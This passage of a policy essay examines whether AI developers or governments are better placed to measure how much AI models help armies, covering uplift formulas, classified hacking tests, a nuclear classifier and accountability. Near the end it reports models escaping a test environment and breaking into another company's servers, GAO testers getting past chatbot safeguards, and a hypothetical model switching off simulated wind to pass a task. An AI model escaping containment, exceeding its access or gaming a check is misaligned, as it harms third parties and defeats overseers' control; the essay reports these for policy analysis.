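Outside assessors can hold security clearances, and the centres Liu names already do secret work for the Pentagon. Whether they can stay independent of the government that clears them is less certain. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they have no financial interest in a developer's success. But each must keep a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The NSA sponsors one of Liu's four candidates, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that funds it.

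A centre's long relationship with its sponsor could also protect it. After decades of work for the sponsor, it has less to fear from one disagreement than a firm that might lose a one-year contract over an unwelcome finding. The Congressional Research Service lists "independent and objective" advice among the relationship's presumed benefits, but that doesn't settle whether a centre would contradict the NSA on a model the administration wanted released. Choosing a centre with a different sponsor would reduce the risk of deference, with few drawbacks.

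The main alternative is for developers to pay the assessors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other signers of an AI accord with the Trump administration agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. This is faster than waiting for Congress and costs taxpayers nothing. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor of model safety may not assess how much the model helps an army.

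Public funding protects an assessor from pressure from the companies but exposes it to pressure from the government, as the proposed cut to the test office shows. A fee on developers, paid to a body that chose the assessors itself, would weaken both. Congress would have to create that body.

Secrecy limits every version of outside review. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. A research centre that checked the NSA's classified benchmark would presumably have to keep its findings secret too. Kelly's bill would partly address this by requiring the Pentagon to give the congressional defence committees a classified briefing on weapon failures at least twice a year. If assessors also sent their findings to those committees, the NSA could not ignore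 an objection without the committees knowing. Voters would still have to trust the legislators, who couldn't disclose the findings.

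## Who has the knowledge to measure military uplift

Measuring military uplift takes knowledge of AI models, which developers know more about, and of the armies that might use them, which states know more about. Neither can freely share what it knows, because states must follow secrecy laws and developers have duties to their customers, so they are likely to make different mistakes in judging uplift.

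### Uplift as a difference between two chances

For any given actor, uplift is a subtraction:

U(actor) = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

P is the chance that the actor reaches a stated goal, so U comes out in percentage points.

The goal needs a deadline, because uplift depends on it. The drone engineer takes twelve weeks without a model and four with one. If she has eight weeks, she succeeds only with the model, so her uplift is 100 points. If she has sixteen weeks, she succeeds either way and her uplift is zero, although the model still saves her eight weeks. Studying the model won't show which deadline is right. That may depend on how often the enemy changes its jamming frequencies, which soldiers at the front know and a software company usually doesn't.

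The formula also leaves out how many people try. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accounts for this in hacking by multiplying the number of extra attacks that AI makes possible by their success rate and the damage per success. AI draws beginners into difficult break-ins, where most of them fail and succeed less often than the experts who were already attacking. Total damage still rises because there are more attacks. The paper estimates the damage at about $68 billion for an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and about $50 billion for a baseline before such systems, so only about $18 billion is new. These totals depend on assumed success rates, so they're more useful for showing how much the choice of baseline matters than as forecasts.

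### How a secret baseline changes the answer

In an invented example, a developer worries that a hostile army will use its model to build a drone that holds its course under jamming. The developer recruits engineers and gives them textbooks, a search engine, free software and three months to build such a drone. Ten per cent succeed. In a similar group that also has the model, 30 per cent succeed. The developer reports an uplift of 20 percentage points.

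According to a secret intelligence estimate, the hostile army is already at 28 per cent because it has captured a good drone and copied parts of it. If the model would bring the army to 30 per cent, the uplift is 2 points, a tenth of what the developer reported. If the developer withdrew the model because of its own test, pipeline inspectors and its own country's army would lose a useful tool, while the hostile army would lose almost nothing.

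That calculation assumes the hostile army does no better with the model than the recruits did. The army might combine the model with the captured drone and reach 45 per cent, an uplift of 17 points. The developer therefore lacks both numbers for this army. Officials who know the 28 per cent still need someone to test the model together with the army's own methods.

In the reverse case, the project has two parts, the navigation software and everything else, and the chance of succeeding at one doesn't depend on the other. The model raises anyone's chance of writing the software from 10 to 80 per cent. The recruits have only a 10 per cent chance of managing everything else, so their overall chance rises from 1 to 8 per cent, an uplift of 7 points. The hostile army lacks only the software. Its factories, test ranges and experienced pilots give it a 90 per cent chance of managing everything else,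 so its overall chance rises from 9 to 72 per cent, an uplift of 63 points.

| Invented case | Developer's test with public means | The hostile army | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army can already do most of it | 10% to 30%, uplift 20 points | 28% to 30%, uplift 2 points | Restricting a model that adds little |
| The army lacks only the step the model supplies | 1% to 8%, uplift 7 points | 9% to 72%, uplift 63 points | Releasing a model that adds a great deal |

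In the reversed case, the model multiplies everyone's chance of success by eight. A result published as a ratio, like the fourfold gain in the biosecurity trial, would be the same for the recruits and the army.

Underestimating uplift is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it. A developer can lift a restriction later, but as Zhang points out, it can't recall a model after publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

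A developer can partly protect itself by testing each step separately. Whoever the adversary is, overall uplift can't exceed the chance of success the model gives on the step it helps with, which is 80 per cent here. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends a similar approach for biology, with separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. The developer can rule out serious uplift without knowing any secrets if the model performs badly at every step, because the worst case is then small. If the model performs well, the worst case is alarming, but the developer learns little about how much the model would help any real army.

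Anthropic reached a similar limit in February 2026. According to Zhang, even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Secret data might not have settled the question, but a developer can hardly judge how much a model would help a state programme without knowing what the programme can already do.

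Developers mostly avoid the difficulty in their published thresholds by measuring uplift against what is publicly available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines a framework that counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", both for weapons of mass destruction and for hacking. That baseline is sensible for the non-experts and moderately skilled hackers the framework names, but it would be the wrong one for an army.

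### What developers can find out

Uplift is success with the model minus success without it, and developers are better placed to measure success with the model. That requires drawing out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation includes writing better instructions, connecting the model to other software, training it further on the task and testing a version without its safeguards. Developers can do all of this, and they know which methods worked on earlier models.

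Testers without that experience are likely to underestimate a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the biosecurity trial with the fourfold gain, novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. On three of the four sets of tasks with expert results for comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. A defence ministry whose testers had the same problem would underestimate P(success with the model).

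Novices in a test will get less than a model's best performance, but whether this matters depends on the adversary. Someone who uses the model for an afternoon will also get less than its best, so the test may accurately measure what that person could do. But an army can assign engineers to the job full-time, and they will learn to get more from the model.

Developers also see what people try to do with their models. Anthropic drew on misuse it had observed when it rewrote its weapons rules. But it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and developers can't monitor an open-weight model after a user downloads it. A hostile army would have good reason to prefer such a model, which it can run on its own computers. So developers probably know least about the users whose uplift would matter most in a war.

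Developers could hire former officers and weapons engineers, who would help them design more realistic tests. But these hires wouldn't provide current baselines, because they would still be bound by secrecy and their knowledge goes out of date, particularly in drone warfare.

### What states know and what they may share

A state can observe an adversary's weapons programme through satellites, intercepted messages, spies and captured equipment. It knows how its own weapons failed in unpublished tests, and its soldiers know how heavily the enemy jams a particular stretch of the front. It can measure uplift in its own army directly by giving the model to one unit and comparing that unit with a similar one that doesn't have it.

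A state's estimates of its adversaries can still be badly wrong. American intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Western agencies made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, greatly underestimating its biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. In the invented example, an agency that was honest about its uncertainty might put the hostile army between 10 and 28 per cent. Assuming the same 30 per cent with the model, the uplift would then be between 2 and 20 points, and the developer's public test result would fall within that range.

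Even if the state's estimate is good, the law limits who can use it. In the United States, a security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but they must also need the particular information for their job. A company needs a separate facility clearance before it can do classified work, and Anthropic's took 18 months. The government treats information about nuclear weapons design even more strictly. It reads the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as covering a design from the moment anyone works it out, inside the government or outside. Export rules are another obstacle for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers, because showing controlled technical data to a foreign employee counts as an export even within the United States.

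Suppose five cleared employees at the developer learn that the hostile army is already at 28 per cent. They may advise the company to drop its restriction, but they can't tell the colleagues who ran the trial why its result was misleading, and the company can't publish the reason. If the estimate was wrong, the people best able to notice a flaw in the comparison never see the estimate.

Companies also have information to protect, since their customers expect private conversations and their training methods are trade secrets. States and developers therefore usually give each other a conclusion or a simplified list, without the evidence behind it.

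### The hacking tests under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2026 gives the job of judging a model to people who already have access to secrets. The text in the Federal Register sets out a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to build the classified benchmark and work out the threshold for a covered frontier model, consulting the White House and NIST, among others.
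2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and other Pentagon officials as appropriate.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may volunteer up to 30 days of early access, with protection for its confidential information and intellectual property.
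5. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure find weaknesses in their systems early.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies completed the framework by the August deadline.

The NSA is a good choice as far as knowledge goes. It breaks into foreign networks, helps defend American ones and tracks other countries' hackers, so it probably knows better than any developer what skilled attackers can do without a model. It can also build tests around software weaknesses that the public doesn't know about. Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training their models on them, intentionally or not.

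The order calls for measuring a model's hacking ability, which is only part of the first term in the subtraction, rather than its uplift. Officials may have taken adversaries' existing skills into account when they set the threshold, but outsiders can't tell. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria, and that foreign developers may hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency. If foreign developers don't submit their models, the NSA will know least about the ones that other countries' armies are most likely to use.

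Developers can learn something from the process, because the order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer that learned only that its model was covered would have to guess which skill led to that result, and couldn't easily use it to improve its own tests. Outside review could reduce this problem, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a form of it.

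The order covers hacking but not conventional weapons, so no part of the process would apply to a model that was excellent at drone guidance and mediocre at breaking into networks. Many of the most capable models will probably be good at both. Officials with 30 days' access to such a model could try some drone problems if the developer agreed, but they would have no benchmark for those problems and no threshold for the results.

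Such a benchmark would also be harder to build than one for hacking. Officials would need soldiers, vehicles and a realistic exercise to learn whether a model helps a battalion move supplies under fire.

### A nuclear classifier built without sharing the secrets

A project on nuclear weapons shows one way a state can share part of what it knows with a developer. From April 2024 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous information out of Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a program that separates conversations that might concern building a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

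The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote hundreds of artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show officials its users' conversations, and the NNSA didn't have to reveal the secrets behind its list.

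The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly, which implies that roughly 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that made no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag 3 or 4 per cent of harmless prompts in a larger sample.

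A small false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harmful conversations are rare. If 20 out of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear topics were attempts to build a weapon, the classifier would catch 19 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so reviewers would read about 50 of those for every dangerous one.

The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic, so outsiders can't check how well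 the classifier works.

The NNSA's knowledge improved the classifier even though the NNSA kept most of that knowledge secret. But the classifier recognises a kind of conversation. It doesn't measure how much closer Claude would bring a weapons programme to a bomb, and Anthropic and the NNSA could have built the classifier without agreeing on a baseline for measuring that.

The method would be harder to apply to conventional weapons. Few people outside a weapons programme need to know how to design a warhead, so the NNSA could list warning signs that rarely appear in innocent work. A similar list for drones would include holding a course without a satellite signal, so the classifier would also flag the engineer's work on pipelines. The state's knowledge of drones is also spread across the armed services, the intelligence agencies and private manufacturers, so Anthropic would have no single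 agency to ask.

### DualChem and the division of labour

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models, developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied the capacity to build the test.

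DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. One might ask how to synthesise a protein using a process that could produce something useful or harmful. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67 per cent correctly.

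The models were also poor at judging danger. Their ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts', and they usually answered even after recognising that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This is some evidence against relying on a model's own refusals to limit uplift, at least in chemistry.

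Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The accuracy figures alone can't show that. A model that scored 50 per cent would add little if novices with a search engine scored 45 per cent, but a great deal if they scored 5 per cent. FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond what the user already knows. That is a lower baseline than everything the user could look up, so it makes a model appear more dangerous.

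Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. Even a private test loses its value as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability, and found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. A smaller group of difficult tasks still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. Recent models have made most of their gains on these kinds of tasks, which researchers think are closer to real risks. A government that wanted to measure military uplift would therefore have to keep paying for new tests.

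### CAISSI's small budget and missing director

Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government must analyse the test results and make the policy decisions. That requires people in government who understand the tests, and CAISI has had trouble keeping them.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns within days of his starting the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post attributed his removal to officials discovering that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left after three months, and the director of NIST has since also run the centre.

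The removal of Burns shows a problem that a larger budget wouldn't solve. Most people who know how to draw out a leading model's full ability learned it at a company that makes such models. There are good reasons to worry about a regulator's ties to a company it tests, especially when that company is in a dispute with the government. But if officials exclude everyone who has worked at these companies, they will have fewer testers with this skill, and their estimates of uplift will tend to be too low.

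CAISSI has also stopped publishing. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told the centre to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. In November, the Associated Press found that the reports had still not resumed. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office.

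A month before the halt, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give the centre new models to test before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement soon disappeared, and that officials had hoped early access would reveal threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse". That hope is one of the few signs that the government meant to look for military uses beyond hacking.

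The American government still has some ability to measure military uplift. CAISI kept testing models internally after it stopped publishing, and the NSA and the NNSA have their own experts. OpenAI's head of global affairs called CAISI capable of sophisticated testing, though OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer a civilian tester it already knew. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money.

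Still, the halt probably makes the measurements worse, because outside researchers can no longer find mistakes in them. Secrecy about the newer framework has the same effect. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework.

The more serious weakness may be that nobody has clearly combined CAISI's experience of testing models with the secret baselines that intelligence agencies hold. A state can have all the information needed to calculate uplift and still get it wrong if the test results and the baselines sit in different agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order leaves the roles and resources for the benchmark unclear and relies on money Congress had already provided. According to the Wall Street Journal report, the section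 of Trump's national security memorandum on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI.

### How to find out who measures better

Nobody has published a direct comparison between a developer's estimates of military uplift and a state's. Several tests could supply one.

A simple way to compare developers' and governments' skill at elicitation would be to give their testers the same model and tasks. If the government's best scores were consistently lower, it would be underestimating what a capable adversary could get from the model. The testers should record whether and how the model completed each task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can hide serious mistakes along the way. For example, a drone might reach its target in a simulation because the model had switched off the simulated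 wind.

To learn how much secret baselines matter, officials could calculate each model's uplift twice, once against public means and once against the secret estimate, and count how often the secret estimate moved a model across the threshold. They could publish that count without revealing anything about a particular adversary. A developer's public test would usually be good enough if this happened for one model in twenty, but if it happened for ten in twenty, developers' decisions about military uplift would be little better than guesses.

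*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to make such estimates comparable. Experts first estimate the baseline risk from attackers who use little or no AI. They then judge how a model's test scores would change the number of attackers, their chances at each stage and the damage they do. A computer draws thousands of samples from the experts' ranges and combines them to show how uncertain the final estimate is. If cleared and uncleared experts separately used this method on the same model, the gap between their estimates would show how much classified information changed the result. A small gap with wide ranges in both groups would suggest that nobody knows the baseline very well.

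A state could test this more directly with its own army. Before a trial, the developer and the ministry would each write down how much uplift they expected from giving a model to drone units. If the developer predicted 20 points, the ministry predicted 5 and the trial found 8, the ministry would have been closer by 9 points. That result could be luck, so it would take a series of trials with different weapons and units to show who was better at predicting uplift.

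The trial would have to account for the drones an army already has. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* distinguishes between helping people create a plan and helping them improve an existing one. It measures improvement by comparing people's plans on one day without the model to their plans the next day with it. Improvement is the more relevant measure for an army, but a ministry should also have a second group revise its designs without the model and subtract that group's gain from the first group's.

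No trial can include a hostile army, so the best available check is to compare predictions with what later appears on the battlefield, such as captured drones that hold their course under jamming. This evidence is weak because armies also improve through practice, foreign suppliers and copying. A state that predicted a large uplift and then saw better enemy drones might have been right about the model, or it might have underestimated the enemy's engineers.

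## Who answers to the public for the judgement

A ministry that predicted uplift better than a developer would have shown that it was well informed. It wouldn't have shown that anyone could correct it when it was wrong. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute claimed to be the accountable one, so it helps to break the word into five questions that people can check:

| Question | Defence or intelligence agency | Developer |
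|---|---|---|
| Who must give reasons? | Officials whom Congress can summon, such as the NSA's director | Executives, mostly when they choose to |
| To whom? | The president, congressional committees (often in secret) and judges if someone sues | The board, investors and, on some risks, state regulators |
| On what published standard? | Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons; none for the hacking tests | Its own usage policy and safety framework, which it can rewrite |
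| Who can overturn the judgement? | The president, Congress by passing a law, and courts on legal grounds | The board, or a government with a legal power such as export control |
| What happens if it is wrong? | Officials may lose their jobs, and their party may lose an election | The company may lose customers or face lawsuits or fines, depending on the harm |

A state agency has more people above it who can reverse its decisions, but a developer publishes more of its rules. If either one decided that a model helped too much with drone guidance and cut off an engineer's firm, she would need both published rules and someone who could reverse the decision.

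### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 are the closest the US government has come to a system for judging uplift, but they cover only hacking. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September 2026 that the White House had not published the finished framework for these reviews, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

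Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework's text in August and sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group says it wants only the procedure, the participants and the legal basis, not the classified benchmark or pass marks. It cites a White House official who acknowledged to Axios that the framework was unclassified but wouldn't release it.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records specify which trusted partners AI companies may give early access to a model. The only legal basis the government identified was a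 draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

The government's main ground for withholding the framework is national security. That exemption protects only properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Someone may have classified the document later, or the official may have been wrong. A judge could settle the matter by reading the seven pages in private, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling. The framework had not appeared by early December.

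Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new capabilities, which is valuable for offensive hacking and worth keeping private. It adds that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The head start justifies hiding the tests, but the lack of a way to certify models is a reason to publish, since voters would want to know if the framework were that thin.

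Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposes publishing the criteria and the definition of a covered model while hiding details that would help attackers. Otherwise, it argues, people will suspect that approvals and refusals depend on political favour. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, showed that this is possible when it published the findings of its own chatbot tests but withheld the methods. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots, and one of their two scenarios involved explosives. The GAO also accepted Anthropic's point that the tests involved too few trials to be statistically significant.

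### Elections, committees, courts and inspectors

Elections give states the strongest claim to accountability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But a voter worried about electricity prices and one worried about targeting software may have cast the same vote, and neither had seen the framework.

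Voters also see little of how a president reaches a decision. When Trump dropped a planned order on AI reviews in May, he said he didn't want to slow innovation. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports, citing unnamed people, that his adviser David Sacks had persuaded him to drop the order in a last-minute call that surprised the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

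Congress can get more information than the public can. The exemptions that officials used against Protect Democracy don't allow them to withhold information from Congress, and the new committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. The White House could still claim executive privilege. A committee that obtained the NSA's estimates could question the agency about them in a closed session. The agency would then answer to the committee, even if the public learned nothing.

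Some legislators want to give the NSA more power first. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill introduced on 10 November would make NSA reviews compulsory for hacking and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not for conventional weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model, unless the government missed its deadline. That would make the NSA's judgement binding, so developers would have more need of an appeal.

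Courts can force the government to produce evidence, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed, but they are slow. In June, according to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, before a court could normally have decided a case. Voluntary arrangements are even harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to delay a model has no order to contest.

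Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified files and report to Congress. The Pentagon and the NSA each have one. They can't reverse a decision, and their independence is fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

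### What developers answer for

A developer's published policies let outsiders see when it changes its position, as they did when Google and OpenAI dropped their old limits on military work. Outsiders can learn less from these policies about the terms for government customers, because the companies negotiate those privately.

Boards and shareholders can overrule executives, but shareholders mainly want the company to prosper. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Its prospectus warned that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #193*. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so this warning carries more weight than a blog post. But a prospectus covers risks to the company, which may not include the danger drones pose to a town.

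In their voluntary accord with the White House, the companies agreed to internal checks as well as outside audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes controls on models during training and use, an internal team to verify those controls, and a board committee to read the audits and ensure that problems are fixed. Reuters reports that the companies aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027. The accord covers hacking, biological and chemical threats. It has no enforcement mechanism, and oversight by a company's own directors does not make the company accountable to the public.

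Employees and reporters can embarrass a company. More than 1,000 people at AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to CBS News. OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract shortly after the contract drew criticism.

OpenAI has also disclosed a serious failure in detail. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations it had invited, had published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's silence about its own reviews. The comparison is fair, but the victim was another company, which could have disclosed the breach itself. If a model failed on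 a classified network, the developer might not know, or might not be free to tell anyone.

Liability is weaker for military products. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A general-purpose model may not meet the first condition, because its developer designed it for everyone. The third condition is still useful because it gives developers a reason to tell the Pentagon if their models are unreliable.

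### What state laws reach

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety framework with the thresholds they use. They must explain material changes to it within 30 days and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety policies.

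SB 53 covers only part of military uplift because it is limited to catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a cyberattack or violent crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore covers help for a terrorist group making nerve gas, but not the engineer's help for a foreign army if soldiers direct the drones.

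The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't have applied to either side's position on "all lawful uses". California could add conventional weapons to its list, but the US Constitution stops states from regulating how the Pentagon operates. Only Congress could extend such a law to military customers.

A clause that would suit the federal framework lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect national security, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

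### Governments that depend on private models

Elected officials also lose control if they can't do their work without a supplier. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that this is already happening. Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that federal agencies use widely, and nobody can reliably identify software that programmers wrote with its help. As agencies delegate more decisions to models, how officials configure and buy a model becomes the policy. Political appointees can dominate that process, whereas ordinary rulemaking requires public notice and comment and relies on career civil servants.

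They worry most about replacing civil servants with models, because a model won't report its superiors to Congress. During Trump's first term, an official's disclosure about withheld military aid to Ukraine led to impeachment proceedings.

Parts of the argument are weaker for the military. American law exempts military functions from the general requirement of public notice and comment, so the Pentagon could write Directive 3000.09 internally long before it bought Claude. Anthropic also cannot alter an installed model, which limits how suddenly it could disrupt the Pentagon. But replacing the model takes months, which leaves a government less free to reject a supplier's terms.

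Goodwin and Salem want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the Pentagon certify that it isn't using AI that way. They cite a 2019 ban on buying from certain Chinese companies, which agencies carried out through public rules. In the longer term, they want the government to build its own models. That would remove the private veto, but also a party that can refuse and tell the public why.

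Suppliers can also influence the state's judgement from inside. Hegseth named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both own defence companies, among the directors of a Pentagon panel called Project Meridian. Drudge Retort's *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency* reports a claim that the panel breaks federal rules on public notice and balanced membership. If the claim is right, two contractors have influence over military policy that is harder for the public to see than a clause in a usage policy.

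### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of lowering the safety standards for military systems. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risks, and that elected and regulatory bodies should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure risks and decide how much is acceptable. They say the companies invoke a race with China to justify faster adoption, and use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do, so that a system can seem to meet a standard it hasn't met.

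Their criticism fits frontier safety frameworks well, since the company that runs the tests also sets the threshold. It is less convincing about who lowered the standards for weapons. The Pentagon has its own safety standards and decides which systems to accept, so a weak standard is partly its choice. In 2026, Anthropic thought its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's restriction on that use removed.

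Starr observed that military organisations, like autocracies, tend to give more weight to total harm to the group than to the harm each individual suffers, while democracies consider both. On his view, neither a defence ministry nor a company should set the threshold alone.

### Mistakes that someone can correct

Either a state agency or a developer could become more accountable without revealing important secrets. An agency could publish its procedure and its criteria for trusted partners, report how many models it judges each year, and allow appeals to someone outside the agency. A developer could publish the exceptions it grants to governments, give notice before loosening a limit, and accept an assessor it can't dismiss. A law would have to require these measures, because each judge can currently withdraw any it adopts voluntarily.

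Whether accountability is worth some loss of knowledge depends on how long mistakes last. Suppose a legislature decides ten cases and gets four wrong, but critics notice and the legislature reverses each mistake after a year. A panel of experts gets two wrong, but nobody can reverse those for five years. The legislature's mistakes last four years in total and the panel's last ten. Governments can reverse contract terms, export licences and supplier exclusions, so the less informed but accountable judge does better on these.

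Releasing a model's weights is different because nobody can undo it. In that case the legislature would make four permanent mistakes and the panel two, so the panel, which is better informed, should decide first and explain its decision afterwards.

The legislature's advantage also depends on critics seeing what it did. If secrecy hid each of its four mistakes for five years, they would last twenty years in total, twice the total for the experts who answer to nobody.

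## What neither safety frameworks nor state controls assess

It isn't clear that anyone assesses how much AI models help with conventional weapons. Developers test their models for a short list of dangers, and governments control the export of a much longer list of goods, but a model that helps an engineer steer a small armed drone may fall outside both lists.

### What the developers' frameworks track

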